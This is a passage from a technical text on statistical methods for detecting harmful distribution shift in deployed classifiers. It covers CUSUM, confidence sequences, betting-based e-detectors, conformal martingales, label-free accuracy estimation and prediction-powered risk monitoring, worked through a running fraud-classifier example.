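Most of the theory assumes a sudden change, such as a replaced sensor or a new definition of fraud. In both benchmarks, gradual changes were harder to detect. Suppose the classifier's error rate rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 100 days. Two successive weeks then differ by only about a third of a percentage point, so a detector that compares each week with the one before is unlikely to detect the change. A baseline that adapts to the stream can absorb part of the rise. The CUSUM above keeps its reference at 5% and would typically raise an alarm when the error rate is around 7%, well below the limit.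 For a certificate, a reference fixed at certification is therefore safer than one that follows the data.

Recurring changes, by contrast, cause unwanted alarms. In the archive, the error rate rises by 1.2 points, to 6.2%, in the first quarter of every year. At that rate the CUSUM raises an alarm after about 48 days on average, so most winters would trigger one. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM for data whose normal behaviour varies. It uses probabilities that depend on earlier data, and the same idea works for seasons. In winter, the operator can compare an error rate of 10% with 6.2% instead of 5%, so that an error adds 0.478 to the CUSUM and a correct answer subtracts 0.041. The adjustment relies on the archive being right about winter, and it should cover only variation that the operator has decided to accept.

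A CUSUM can miss short, recurring faults. Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 15% every Monday. W gains about 2.9 that day, then loses 0.8 on each normal day, and is usually back near zero by the weekend. The fault can therefore continue for weeks without an alarm, although the weekly average error rate is only 6.4%, which is within the limit. An operator who suspects such a pattern can run a separate CUSUM for each weekday, but each would receive only 50 checked cases a week. At a 15% error rate, the Monday CUSUM would need about 90 cases, or two Mondays, to raise an alarm.

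## Monitors that stay valid when checked continuously

The CUSUM in the running example raises a false alarm about once in 325 days, but only if the checked cases are independent and the error rate at certification was exactly 5%. The operator can't know that rate. Other monitors limit false alarms without this knowledge and let the operator look at the results after every case.

### Why a repeated 5% test ends in a false alarm

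A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the operator runs it. If the operator tests each day's cases separately, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 99% after 90 days.

When each test uses all the data collected so far, the probability of at least one false alarm grows more slowly because successive tests share data, as they do with sliding windows. With normally distributed data and a two-sided 5% test, this probability is 19% after 10 equally spaced tests and 37% after 100. It still approaches 100%, because the distance between the sample average and the true mean, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

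Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with yes-or-no data and a lower confidence bound that was allowed to fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But when they recomputed it after each new observation, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once quickly passed 10%.

The operator could make each test stricter than the one before. If the i-th test uses the level 6δ/(π²i²), the levels add up to δ, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most δ. For δ = 5%, the level is 0.03% at the tenth test and 0.0003% at the hundredth. This schedule wastes data because it ignores the overlap between the tests. A steeper schedule, δ/2ⁱ, is so strict that the bound stops tightening as data accumulate.

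### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence bounds that hold at all times at once. For a lower bound Lₜ on a risk R, this means

P(Lₜ > R for at least one t ≥ 1) ≤ δ

An ordinary confidence bound has guaranteed coverage only at a single sample size that the operator chose beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the operator can check the result after every case and stop whenever it seems clear, and the guarantee still holds.

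A bound that stays valid under continuous checking needs a wider margin than an ordinary one. After 75 errors in 500 cases, an ordinary 95% lower bound on the error rate is 12.4%. One simple confidence sequence, which gives equal prior weight to every possible error rate, gives a bound just under 10%. An operator who checks the data every day would therefore need slightly more evidence to conclude that the classifier's error rate exceeds its certified limit.

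### Comparing the live risk with the certified risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a monitor for harmful shifts:

1. Choose the tolerance ε_tol and an acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. Split δ into δ_S for the certification data and δ_T for the live data, usually half each.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the risk at certification that fails with probability at most δ_S. An ordinary bound is enough, because the operator computes it only once.
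3. After each checked case or batch, update the lower bound Lₜ on the live risk, using a confidence sequence that fails with probability at most δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε_tol.

If the shift is benign, meaning that the true live risk is no more than ε_tol above the true certified risk, the probability that this monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ. In that case, an alarm can happen only if Lₜ was too high at some point or U was too low, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to at most δ_S + δ_T = δ. The proof works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because it concerns only the risk.

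In the running example, the bound U makes the alarm threshold too high. If the classifier got 9 of the 179 certification cases wrong, U is 9.3% at δ_S = 2.5%, and the alarm threshold is 14.3%. An error rate of 13% would never count as proven harm. With 1,000 certification cases and 50 errors, U would be 6.5% and the threshold 11.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of U + ε_tol, which suits a certificate better. The operator then raises an alarm when Lₜ exceeds 10% and can use the whole δ for the live data.

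Their main simulation also includes harmful shifts that the monitor usually can't prove harmful. A classifier separates two overlapping groups of points, and class 1 makes up 25% of cases at certification. The published set-up implies that the classifier errs on about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. With a tolerance of five points, a shift is harmful once class 1 exceeds about 44% of cases. But with 1,000 certification cases, U is about 2.5 points above the measured risk, so the threshold is near 20%. The error rate reaches that threshold only when class 1 makes up about 53% of cases. Shifts that raise class 1 to between about 44% and 53% are therefore harmful but will usually go unnoticed, however long the monitor runs.

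Podkopaev and Ramdas ran this simulation for 20 shares of class 1, with up to 2,000 live cases in batches of 50 and 250 repetitions. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that the limits on the loss permit. Newer bounds that adapt to the variance in the data detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer cases.

They also tested the monitor on real images with artificial damage. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits that had been blurred, moved within the frame or scribbled over, and the monitor looked for a rise of ten points in the error rate. Over 50 runs, only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to the human eye. The second test used a model that outputs a set of answers, which omitted the right one for about 10% of clean photographs. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three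 levels of fog was consistently harmful. As expected, the fog was less harmful when the sets were larger.

### The inertia of a running average

When the live risk keeps changing, Lₜ bounds the average risk since deployment, so the confidence sequence must stay valid when the risk varies. For this, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which requires only that cases be independent.

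The slow response of this average is worst after a long good record. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 5% for its first 10,000 checked cases, and the rate then jumps to 12%. The average reaches 10% after n more cases, where

(500 + 0.12n) / (10,000 + n) = 0.10

The solution is n = 25,000, or 500 days at 50 checks a day. The lower bound must also exceed 10%, which takes roughly another 10,000 cases. By then the classifier has been above its certified limit for almost two years.

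In the drift experiment by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the monitor consistently detected the harm. But the share of class 1 began to rise after only 200 cases and went up by ten percentage points every 200 cases, so no long record of good performance had built up to make detection harder.

### Testing by betting

Confidence sequences can be built from bets, and the same bets can also test the current risk instead of the average. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, case after case, that the classifier's error rate is above 10%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the gambler's wealth after t cases as

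Mₜ = Π (from i = 1 to t) of [1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)]

Here zᵢ is the loss on case i (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer), ε is the limit of 10%, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. The gambler may use earlier cases in any way to choose λᵢ, but must choose it before seeing case i. If λᵢ stays below 1/ε = 10, the wealth never falls to zero.

With λ = 0.222, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.978. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1, so the game is fair. The wealth shrinks on average at any lower error rate and tends to grow at 12%.

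By Ville's inequality, if the game is fair or unfavourable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth still can't exceed the initial 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The multipliers, 1.2 for an error and 0.978 for a correct answer, are the likelihood ratios 0.12/0.10 and 0.88/0.90, so this bet resembles a CUSUM step tuned to a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%. But the betting argument also works for any loss between 0 and 1, and the cases don't have to be independent. It requires only that the expected loss on the next case, given everything observed so far, never exceeds 10%.

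Having a separate gambler bet against each possible limit gives a confidence sequence. The lower bound Lₜ is the smallest limit whose gambler's wealth hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

If the error rate is 12% from the start, the wealth takes about 1,400 cases, or four weeks, to reach 20. Most of that time is due to the small difference between 12% and 10%, which is hard to detect with any method.

### Monitoring the current risk

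Timans and colleagues use the wealth process to test whether the risk exceeds the limit at any moment, not on average since deployment. This matches the certificate better, but with a fixed bet, a long good record still delays detection. Over 10,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the gambler above loses until the logarithm of the wealth is about −122. If the error rate then jumps to 12%, regaining that loss takes about 60,000 cases, even more than the running average needs. Timans and colleagues derive the general result that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the change.

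The remedy is to bet only when there seems to be something to win. Their bet is

λₜ = (p̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (p̂ − ε)²)

where p̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the earlier losses. They set the bet to zero if p̂ is below the limit and cap it at 1/(2ε). With p̂ at 15% and a limit of 10%, the bet is 0.38. With p̂ at 9%, the gambler keeps the wealth for later.

If p̂ is estimated from all past cases, the gambler in the example won't bet until the average has passed 10%, which again takes 25,000 cases. Estimating p̂ from a sliding window of recent cases helps, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the window affects only the size of the bets. But too short a window makes the bets erratic. With 200 cases at a 12% error rate, the standard error of p̂ is 2.3 points, more than the two-point excess the gambler hopes to exploit. With 1,000 cases, it is one point.

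Timans and colleagues tested the method on three streams, with the risk limit and the false-alarm probability both set to 10%. In the first, a classifier had to flag unfamiliar images as their share grew in stages. The second used satellite images of land use from the five years after the training data ended, and the third used sensor readings from a decaying ship's turbine. They monitored many possible decision thresholds at once and repeated each experiment 50 times. The table gives the average number of steps, at one case per step, between the true risk passing the limit and the alarm.

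| Stream | Data used | Plain average above the limit | Thresholds with too many false alarms, plain average | Betting | Empirical-Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | All past cases | 408 | 4% | 563 | 807 |
| Unfamiliar images | Last 50 cases | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | All past cases | 166 | 2% | 262 | 324 |
| Satellite images | Last 50 cases | 101 | 6% | 239 | 334 |
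| Ship's turbine | All past cases | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 | 3,527 |
| Ship's turbine | Last 50 cases | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

The plain average is fast with a short window, but on the first stream it raised too many false alarms for 71% of the thresholds. The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, and it was faster than the monitor based on the empirical-Bernstein bound. Since a 10% false-alarm rate would be acceptable, having none suggests that the betting monitor is more conservative than necessary, which slows detection.

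Larger batches reduced the delay in steps but not in labels. With the window of 50 on the first stream, the delay fell from 349 steps with one case per step to 131 steps with 50 cases per step. The number of labels rose from 349 to 6,550, which would matter to an operator who pays for each check.

The guarantee holds over time for each decision threshold, but it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best. This limitation doesn't affect the classifier in the running example, which has a single fixed threshold.

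### Starting a new bet with every case

Adaptive bets reduce the influence of a long good record but don't remove it, because the test must still recover what it lost on bets before the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a more thorough fix, going back to Lorden, in which the operator starts a separate test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. The test that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover, so the delay no longer depends on how long the classifier worked well.

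However, the guarantee changes because the operator keeps starting new tests. Each test has a probability of up to δ of a false alarm, so one will normally come eventually. Lorden proved that the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With δ = 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 cases, less than half a day of checks, so the operator needs a far smaller δ than for a single test.

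Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed this idea into a general method. In betting terms, a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins the game before every case, and the operator watches the total wealth of all gamblers. If they all place the same bet, the total follows a simple recursion:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)], with M₀ = 0

With λ = 0.222, two correct answers followed by an error give totals of 0.98, 1.93 and 3.52. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. The CUSUM version tracks the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total, replacing 1 + Mₜ₋₁ with the larger of 1 and Mₜ₋₁.

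The operator raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α. The average run length is then at least 1/α, for the following reason. Let τ be the number of cases until the alarm. By then, τ gamblers have joined with a wealth of 1 each. Since the game isn't favourable as long as the error rate stays within the limit, their expected total wealth can't exceed the expected total they brought:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative process M that satisfies E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ while there is no change. If the alarm is raised when M reaches 1/α, then M_τ is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the average run length, E[τ], is also at least 1/α. The argument does not require independent cases, a known error rate or a simulation to find the threshold.

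In the running example, the threshold 1/α is 18,250, the number of checks in a year. While the error rate is 5%, M averages about 89. When the rate jumps to 12%, M reaches the threshold after roughly 1,450 cases, or a month. The running average and its confidence sequence took about 35,000 cases to detect the same jump.

The guaranteed threshold can be higher than necessary, especially in the CUSUM version. The earlier CUSUM had an average run length of 16,250 cases with a threshold of 5.4 on the logarithmic scale. Guaranteeing the same run length through the e-detector argument would require a threshold of ln 16,250 = 9.7, which would delay detection of a jump from 5% to 10% by about four days. Tracking the total wealth avoids most of this delay. The total is never smaller than the richest gambler's wealth, so with the same threshold it never raises the alarm later.

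The operator also has to choose the bet without knowing how far the error rate will rise. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can run versions tuned to 12%, 15% and 20% and monitor their average. In the worst case, one version has to reach three times the threshold by itself, which would delay detection of a jump to 12% by about 500 cases. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of versions needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

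Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They defined poor form as an average of −1 or lower and good form as an average above 1, and assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. The example shows that the method needs few assumptions, but one data stream isn't enough to establish how quickly it usually detects a change.

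### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

A 5% bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm covers the monitor's whole life. With an average run length of 18,250 cases, an operator who resets the monitor after each alarm gets at most about one false alarm per 18,250 cases in the long run. Over ten years, with the error rate exactly at the limit, a monitor with the 5% bound would probably raise no false alarm, while one with that average run length might raise up to ten.

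A long average run length does not rule out early false alarms. A monitor that raised a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise ran for decades without one, would still have a long average. E-detectors also limit early false alarms. The gamblers' expected total after n cases is at most n, so the probability of a false alarm within the first n cases is at most nα. With α = 1/18,250, that probability is at most 8.2% in the first month.

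If the total probability of a false alarm is to stay below 5% forever, the part left for any single month must shrink towards zero as time passes. The monitor therefore needs ever stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and its detection delay grows without limit the later the change comes. No design can avoid this, so a monitor with a bounded delay will raise false alarms from time to time.

For a certificate that must stay in force for months, the frequency guarantee seems better, because the operator wants to detect late changes as quickly as early ones. A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits a short trial period, or a system that would be permanently withdrawn after a single alarm. How small α should be depends on the consequences of alarms and missed shifts.

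### Conformal test martingales

An operator can also bet that the data are not exchangeable, without naming any limit on the risk. Vovk and colleagues proposed conformal test martingales for this purpose. They work in three steps:

1. Give each case a conformity score, which is low if the case looks unusual. For a classifier, the score can be low when the model considered many other answers more likely than the correct one.
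2. Compute a p-value for the new case, namely the share of cases so far, itself included, with a score no higher than its own. Ties are broken at random.
3. Bet on small p-values, for example by multiplying the wealth by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before. The operator can also let a new gambler join with each case, which turns the martingale into an e-detector.

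Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on their simulated classifier, with 50 runs for each pattern of change. The error rates in the table follow from their set-up.

| Share of class 1 | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% from the first case | 26% | No detection |
| 25% for 100 cases, then 75% | 12.7%, then 26% | Detection in a small fraction of runs |
| From 10% to 45%, five points every 75 cases | From 9% to 18% | Little evidence |
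| From 50% to 85%, five points every 75 cases | From 19% to 29% | Little evidence |
| From 10% to 90%, 20 points every 150 cases | From 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

The method cannot detect the shift in the first row, where every case in the stream comes from the shifted distribution, because the cases are exchangeable with one another. The martingale also does not distinguish the third row from the fourth, although Podkopaev and Ramdas count only the fourth as harmful. They also point out that the evidence of a shift can fade as the shifted cases become the norm.

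The comparison slightly favors the risk monitor, which could compare live cases with 1,000 certification cases, while the martingale started with none or with 100. An operator could give the martingale the 179 certification cases first. But no number of earlier cases would let it distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, because it tests only whether the data have changed.

A weighted version can ignore changes that the operator expects. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to monitor a null hypothesis that adapts. For example, if the operator expects new accounts to rise from 10% to 20% of cases, each earlier case from a new account gets a weight of 2 and every other earlier case a weight of 0.89. The p-value becomes a weighted share. If the weights are right, the expected change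 in the mix no longer makes the wealth grow, but a new definition of fraud still can. Someone has to choose or estimate the weights, though, and wrong ones can cause false alarms.

### Learning the direction of the shift

For text and images, the operator has to decide what the bets should be about. A monitor for one particular change, such as longer messages, may miss all others, while a general measure of difference responds slowly to each. Zhou and colleagues let the monitor learn the direction of the shift from the stream itself. With each new case, it does the following:

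1. Estimate from past cases when a change may have occurred.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the cases before that point from those after it.
3. Score the new case with this classifier, and subtract the average score of a calibration set collected before monitoring began. The difference is the return r.
4. Update the total wealth by Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + 0.5r), and raise an alarm at 1/α.

If a new restaurant review scores 0.8 and the calibration reviews average 0.5, the return is 0.3 and the multiplier is 1.15. The classifier can be as complex as the operator likes, because it is never trained on a new case before scoring it. If nothing has changed, a new case scores no higher on average than one from the calibration distribution, so no strategy for choosing classifiers can raise the expected multiplier above 1. The calibration cases must also be kept out of training, or the comparison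 would be unfair.

The e-detector argument would hold exactly if the operator knew the true average score before the change. A calibration set gives only an estimate, so Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration cases were enough for run lengths of up to 10,000. With 10, the monitor fell short at the longest setting.

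These are averages over many calibration sets, and an operator has only one. If 52% of reviews mention the restaurant's atmosphere, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of nine percentage points. A sample with too few such reviews could make ordinary live reviews look like a shift and cause early false alarms. At a run length of 300, Zhou and colleagues found almost the same spread of alarm times with 30 cases as with the true average. For the year-long run length in the running example, a larger calibration set would be a sensible precaution.

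They compared several ways of representing the data. One used embeddings, which are learned representations of text or images. Another used each case's answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model had proposed about what might have changed. An ensemble averaged the two detectors. For comparison, they ran conformal martingales with scores fixed in advance.

| Stream | Change | Fastest learned monitor |
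|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
| Photographs of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Photographs of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Edits to AI-written clinical notes | The supplier updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings |

The learned monitors generally detected changes faster than the fixed ones at the same nominal run length. A fixed monitor was slow on the reviews even when its creators had given it a written description of the coming change, probably because the description translated poorly into a direction among the embeddings. The question-based monitor found the right question on its own, for example whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. Its model fees were a median of $1.64 to $13.59 per stream of only 250 to 350 cases. Because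 of this cost, Zhou and colleagues ran it 30 times per experiment instead of 100, so small differences in its ranking may be due to chance.

The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a model update. A program drafted each note and a clinician corrected it. On average, the questions about unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Clinicians also reported better structure and less irrelevant information. The monitor had therefore raised its alarm over an improvement, but the operator would have had to check the notes for errors to know that.

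## Monitoring when correct answers are late or missing

In the running example, the operator can check 50 randomly chosen cases a day and learn the correct answers at once, but many operators can't do this. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only from an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, and that a loan may default months after the decision to lend. Several methods try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases, which have an input and a prediction but no correct answer yet.

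### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every harmful shift

Two imaginary worlds are enough to prove that no such method always works:

- World A: the inputs follow a distribution Q, and the correct answers follow the old rule. The classifier errs on 5% of cases.
- World B: the inputs follow the same Q, but the correct answer has changed for a tenth of the inputs that the classifier used to get right. It now errs on 14.5%.

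The unlabelled data have the same distribution in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only these data is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in A, it also has a 5% chance of detecting the harm in B. The bank's new definition of fraud was a shift of this kind. A larger unlabelled sample gives a better estimate of Q but no information about which labelling rule applies, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains.

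Every method that estimates accuracy without labels needs an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and answers. Assuming either pure covariate shift or pure label shift meets this condition, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

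Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a payment matches a suspicious pattern, and it flags every payment that does. With the earlier error rates of 23% on the rare class and 3% on the common one, it flags 10.4% of cases at certification and 31.1% later. Under covariate shift, the error rates among flagged and unflagged payments stay the same, so the overall error rate is 9.8% and the shift is benign. Under label shift, the rare class must have grown to 38% of cases, so the overall error rate is 10.6% and the shift is harmful.

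Leest and colleagues measured how large an error the wrong assumption can cause. They used two methods to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble current ones, and assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport pairs current cases with old ones and copies the old answers, which assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 simulated draws.

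| Simulated cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A faulty database join records zero activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method.

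### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to trust the model's own probabilities. If the classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 95%, the estimated error rate is 5%. This requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on old data rarely stay calibrated on new data.

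Average Thresholded Confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. If 9 of the 179 certification cases were wrong, the operator sets the threshold just above the ninth-lowest confidence, say at 0.70. If 80 of today's 1,000 cases fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 8%. The estimate is correct as long as the share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate, even if those cases aren't the wrong ones.

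Garg and colleagues tested this method on image and language benchmarks with corrupted images, rebuilt test sets and unfamiliar subpopulations. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the running example, the estimate would still have the 1.6-point standard error from the 179 certification cases, no matter how many unlabelled cases arrive. Garg and colleagues say that the method must fail under some shifts, and the bank's new definition of fraud is one of them.

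The same weakness affects more elaborate versions. *Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals into a statistical test for a loss of accuracy that limits false alarms under stated conditions. In one satellite-image subset of its roughly 29,000 experiments, the test detected accuracy losses above 3% with 100% accuracy. But the test is designed for covariate shift, so this result doesn't show whether it would detect a loss caused by a change in the correct answers. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which introduces a confidence-based tool called MOVAL, recommends using the tool alongside standard validation, not in its place.

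### Predicting errors with a second model

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the fully labelled risk test by replacing true errors with estimated ones:

1. Train a second model on labelled cases to predict the first model's error from the input.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off for the predicted error. Cases above it are suspects. The cut-off should catch as many real errors as possible while keeping false suspects below a limit, such as 20% of all suspects.
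3. In live operation, compute a lower confidence bound on the share of suspects and subtract the share of false suspects found during calibration. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the permitted error rate.

Suppose 4% of calibration cases are suspects, made up of 3.2% real errors and 0.8% false suspects. If 12% of live cases are suspects and still at most 0.8% are false suspects, then, ignoring sampling error, at least 11.2% are errors.

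The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of false suspects, averaged since deployment, doesn't rise above its calibration value. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests, but an ordinary covariate shift can break the assumption. If suspicious cases triple and the second model is as reliable on them as before, false suspects also triple, to 2.4%. The conclusion still holds in this example because the true error rate, including errors the second model missed, is about 11.3%.

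The assumption does nothing to prevent missed shifts, such as the bank's new definition of fraud.

In the main experiment, the second model predicted errors poorly, with an R² of 0.10 to 0.26. Across more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, the method nevertheless detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors without a cut-off detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. A shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with true labels, so the two methods had different lists of harmful shifts to detect, and the percentages measure how well each method agreed with its own test run on true labels.

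The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate income classifier for each US state and Puerto Rico on 2014 data, then applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter to an operator.

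### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they also agree on new inputs, the training data probably settle the answers there. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong, possibly including the deployed one. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a monitor called D3M:

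1. Train a network that learns a probability distribution for its last layer's outputs, and use the average prediction as the deployed model.
2. On held-out inputs, draw many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution. Record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
3. Compute the same figure for a batch of live inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

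With D3M, the operator doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are confidential. Detectron, an earlier method that trains further models to disagree, does need the training data. The table shows how often each method detected a shift known to be harmful, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
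|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images, different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

On the heart data, D3M's detection rate with 50 cases varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. In another test, they trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18–52 and added other age groups, performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

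D3M's theory assumes that the correct answer for each input never changes, so it does not cover concept shift. Even under that assumption, if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed model as much on the old data as on the new, D3M's detection rate is no better than roughly its false-alarm rate, regardless of sample size. This is more likely when the deployed model is poorly trained.

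D3M may also be closer to a confidence monitor than its description suggests. It draws each alternative answer at random from the class probabilities, so a prediction with 70% confidence produces a disagreement in about 30% of draws, before an adjustment that makes the draws more varied. It is therefore likely to miss confident errors too.

### Correcting imputed labels with a few true ones

A small random sample of true labels removes the need to assume anything about the shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a method, PPRM, that combines such a sample with imputed labels, which another model supplies for all cases. With n checked and N unchecked cases in a period, the estimated risk is

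R̂ = η · (average imputed loss on the N unchecked cases) + (average true loss on the n checked cases) − η · (average imputed loss on the n checked cases)

The imputed loss is the loss the model would have if the imputed label were correct, and η sets how much weight the imputed labels receive. Suppose η is 1 and the model's error rate on today's 950 unchecked cases is 12% when measured against the imputed labels. On the 50 checked cases, its error rate is 10% against the imputed labels but 6% against the true labels. The estimated error rate is 12% + 6% − 10% = 8%.

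The estimate is unbiased even if the imputed labels are poor, provided that the checked cases are chosen at random and the operator sets η using only earlier data. Both groups then come from the same distribution, so their average imputed losses have the same expected value and cancel, leaving the expected true loss.

Good imputed labels reduce the variance. For 50 checked and 950 unchecked cases at a true error rate of 10%, the next table shows how many random checks would be needed for the same precision without imputation.

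| Imputed labels | Equivalent checks, η = 1 | Equivalent checks, best η |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal 80% of errors and wrongly mark 2% of correct answers | 105 | 121 |
| Reveal 30% of errors and wrongly mark 5% of correct answers | 38 | 54 |

When the imputed labels are poor, using them with η = 1 is worse than ignoring them. PPRM therefore estimates the best η from a window of past periods. If the imputed labels are useless, η falls towards zero and the method performs about as well as the labelled test alone.

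Imputation leads to an earlier alarm only if the fall in variance outweighs the effect of a wider range of possible estimates. With η = 1, a period's estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the confidence sequence must allow for this. Like the labelled test, PPRM responds slowly after a long good record.

The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, with an overall false-alarm limit of 25%, which is high for a certificate. In the image test, noise gradually increased until the risk passed its limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when using the true labels alone. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the test. PPRM also worked when the deployed model itself supplied the imputed labels, with alarms at about steps 760 and 790. That version used squared loss on the class probabilities, because if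 answers were scored only as right or wrong, the model's imputed labels would always match its predictions and show no errors.

The telecoms test monitored a receiver with 16 antennas as the direction of the incoming signal drifted. The true labels came from pilot symbols, which are known to the receiver in advance. The receiver's decoder supplied the imputed labels for ordinary data. PPRM again raised the alarm earlier on average.

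### Language models as judges

For a system that answers questions in text, the imputed labels can come from a second language model acting as a judge. In the PPRM experiments, the monitored system was a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering general, medical and social questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the risk passed its limit at step 280. In the main comparison, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled test at about step 530. Using a better judge made a larger difference than this. With adaptive η, the average alarm came at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

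For the harder questions, the experimenters chose ones that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly, so the smaller judge from the same family probably got many of them wrong too. A judge in a real deployment can also share the monitored model's mistakes, and it then approves wrong answers just when the error rate is rising.

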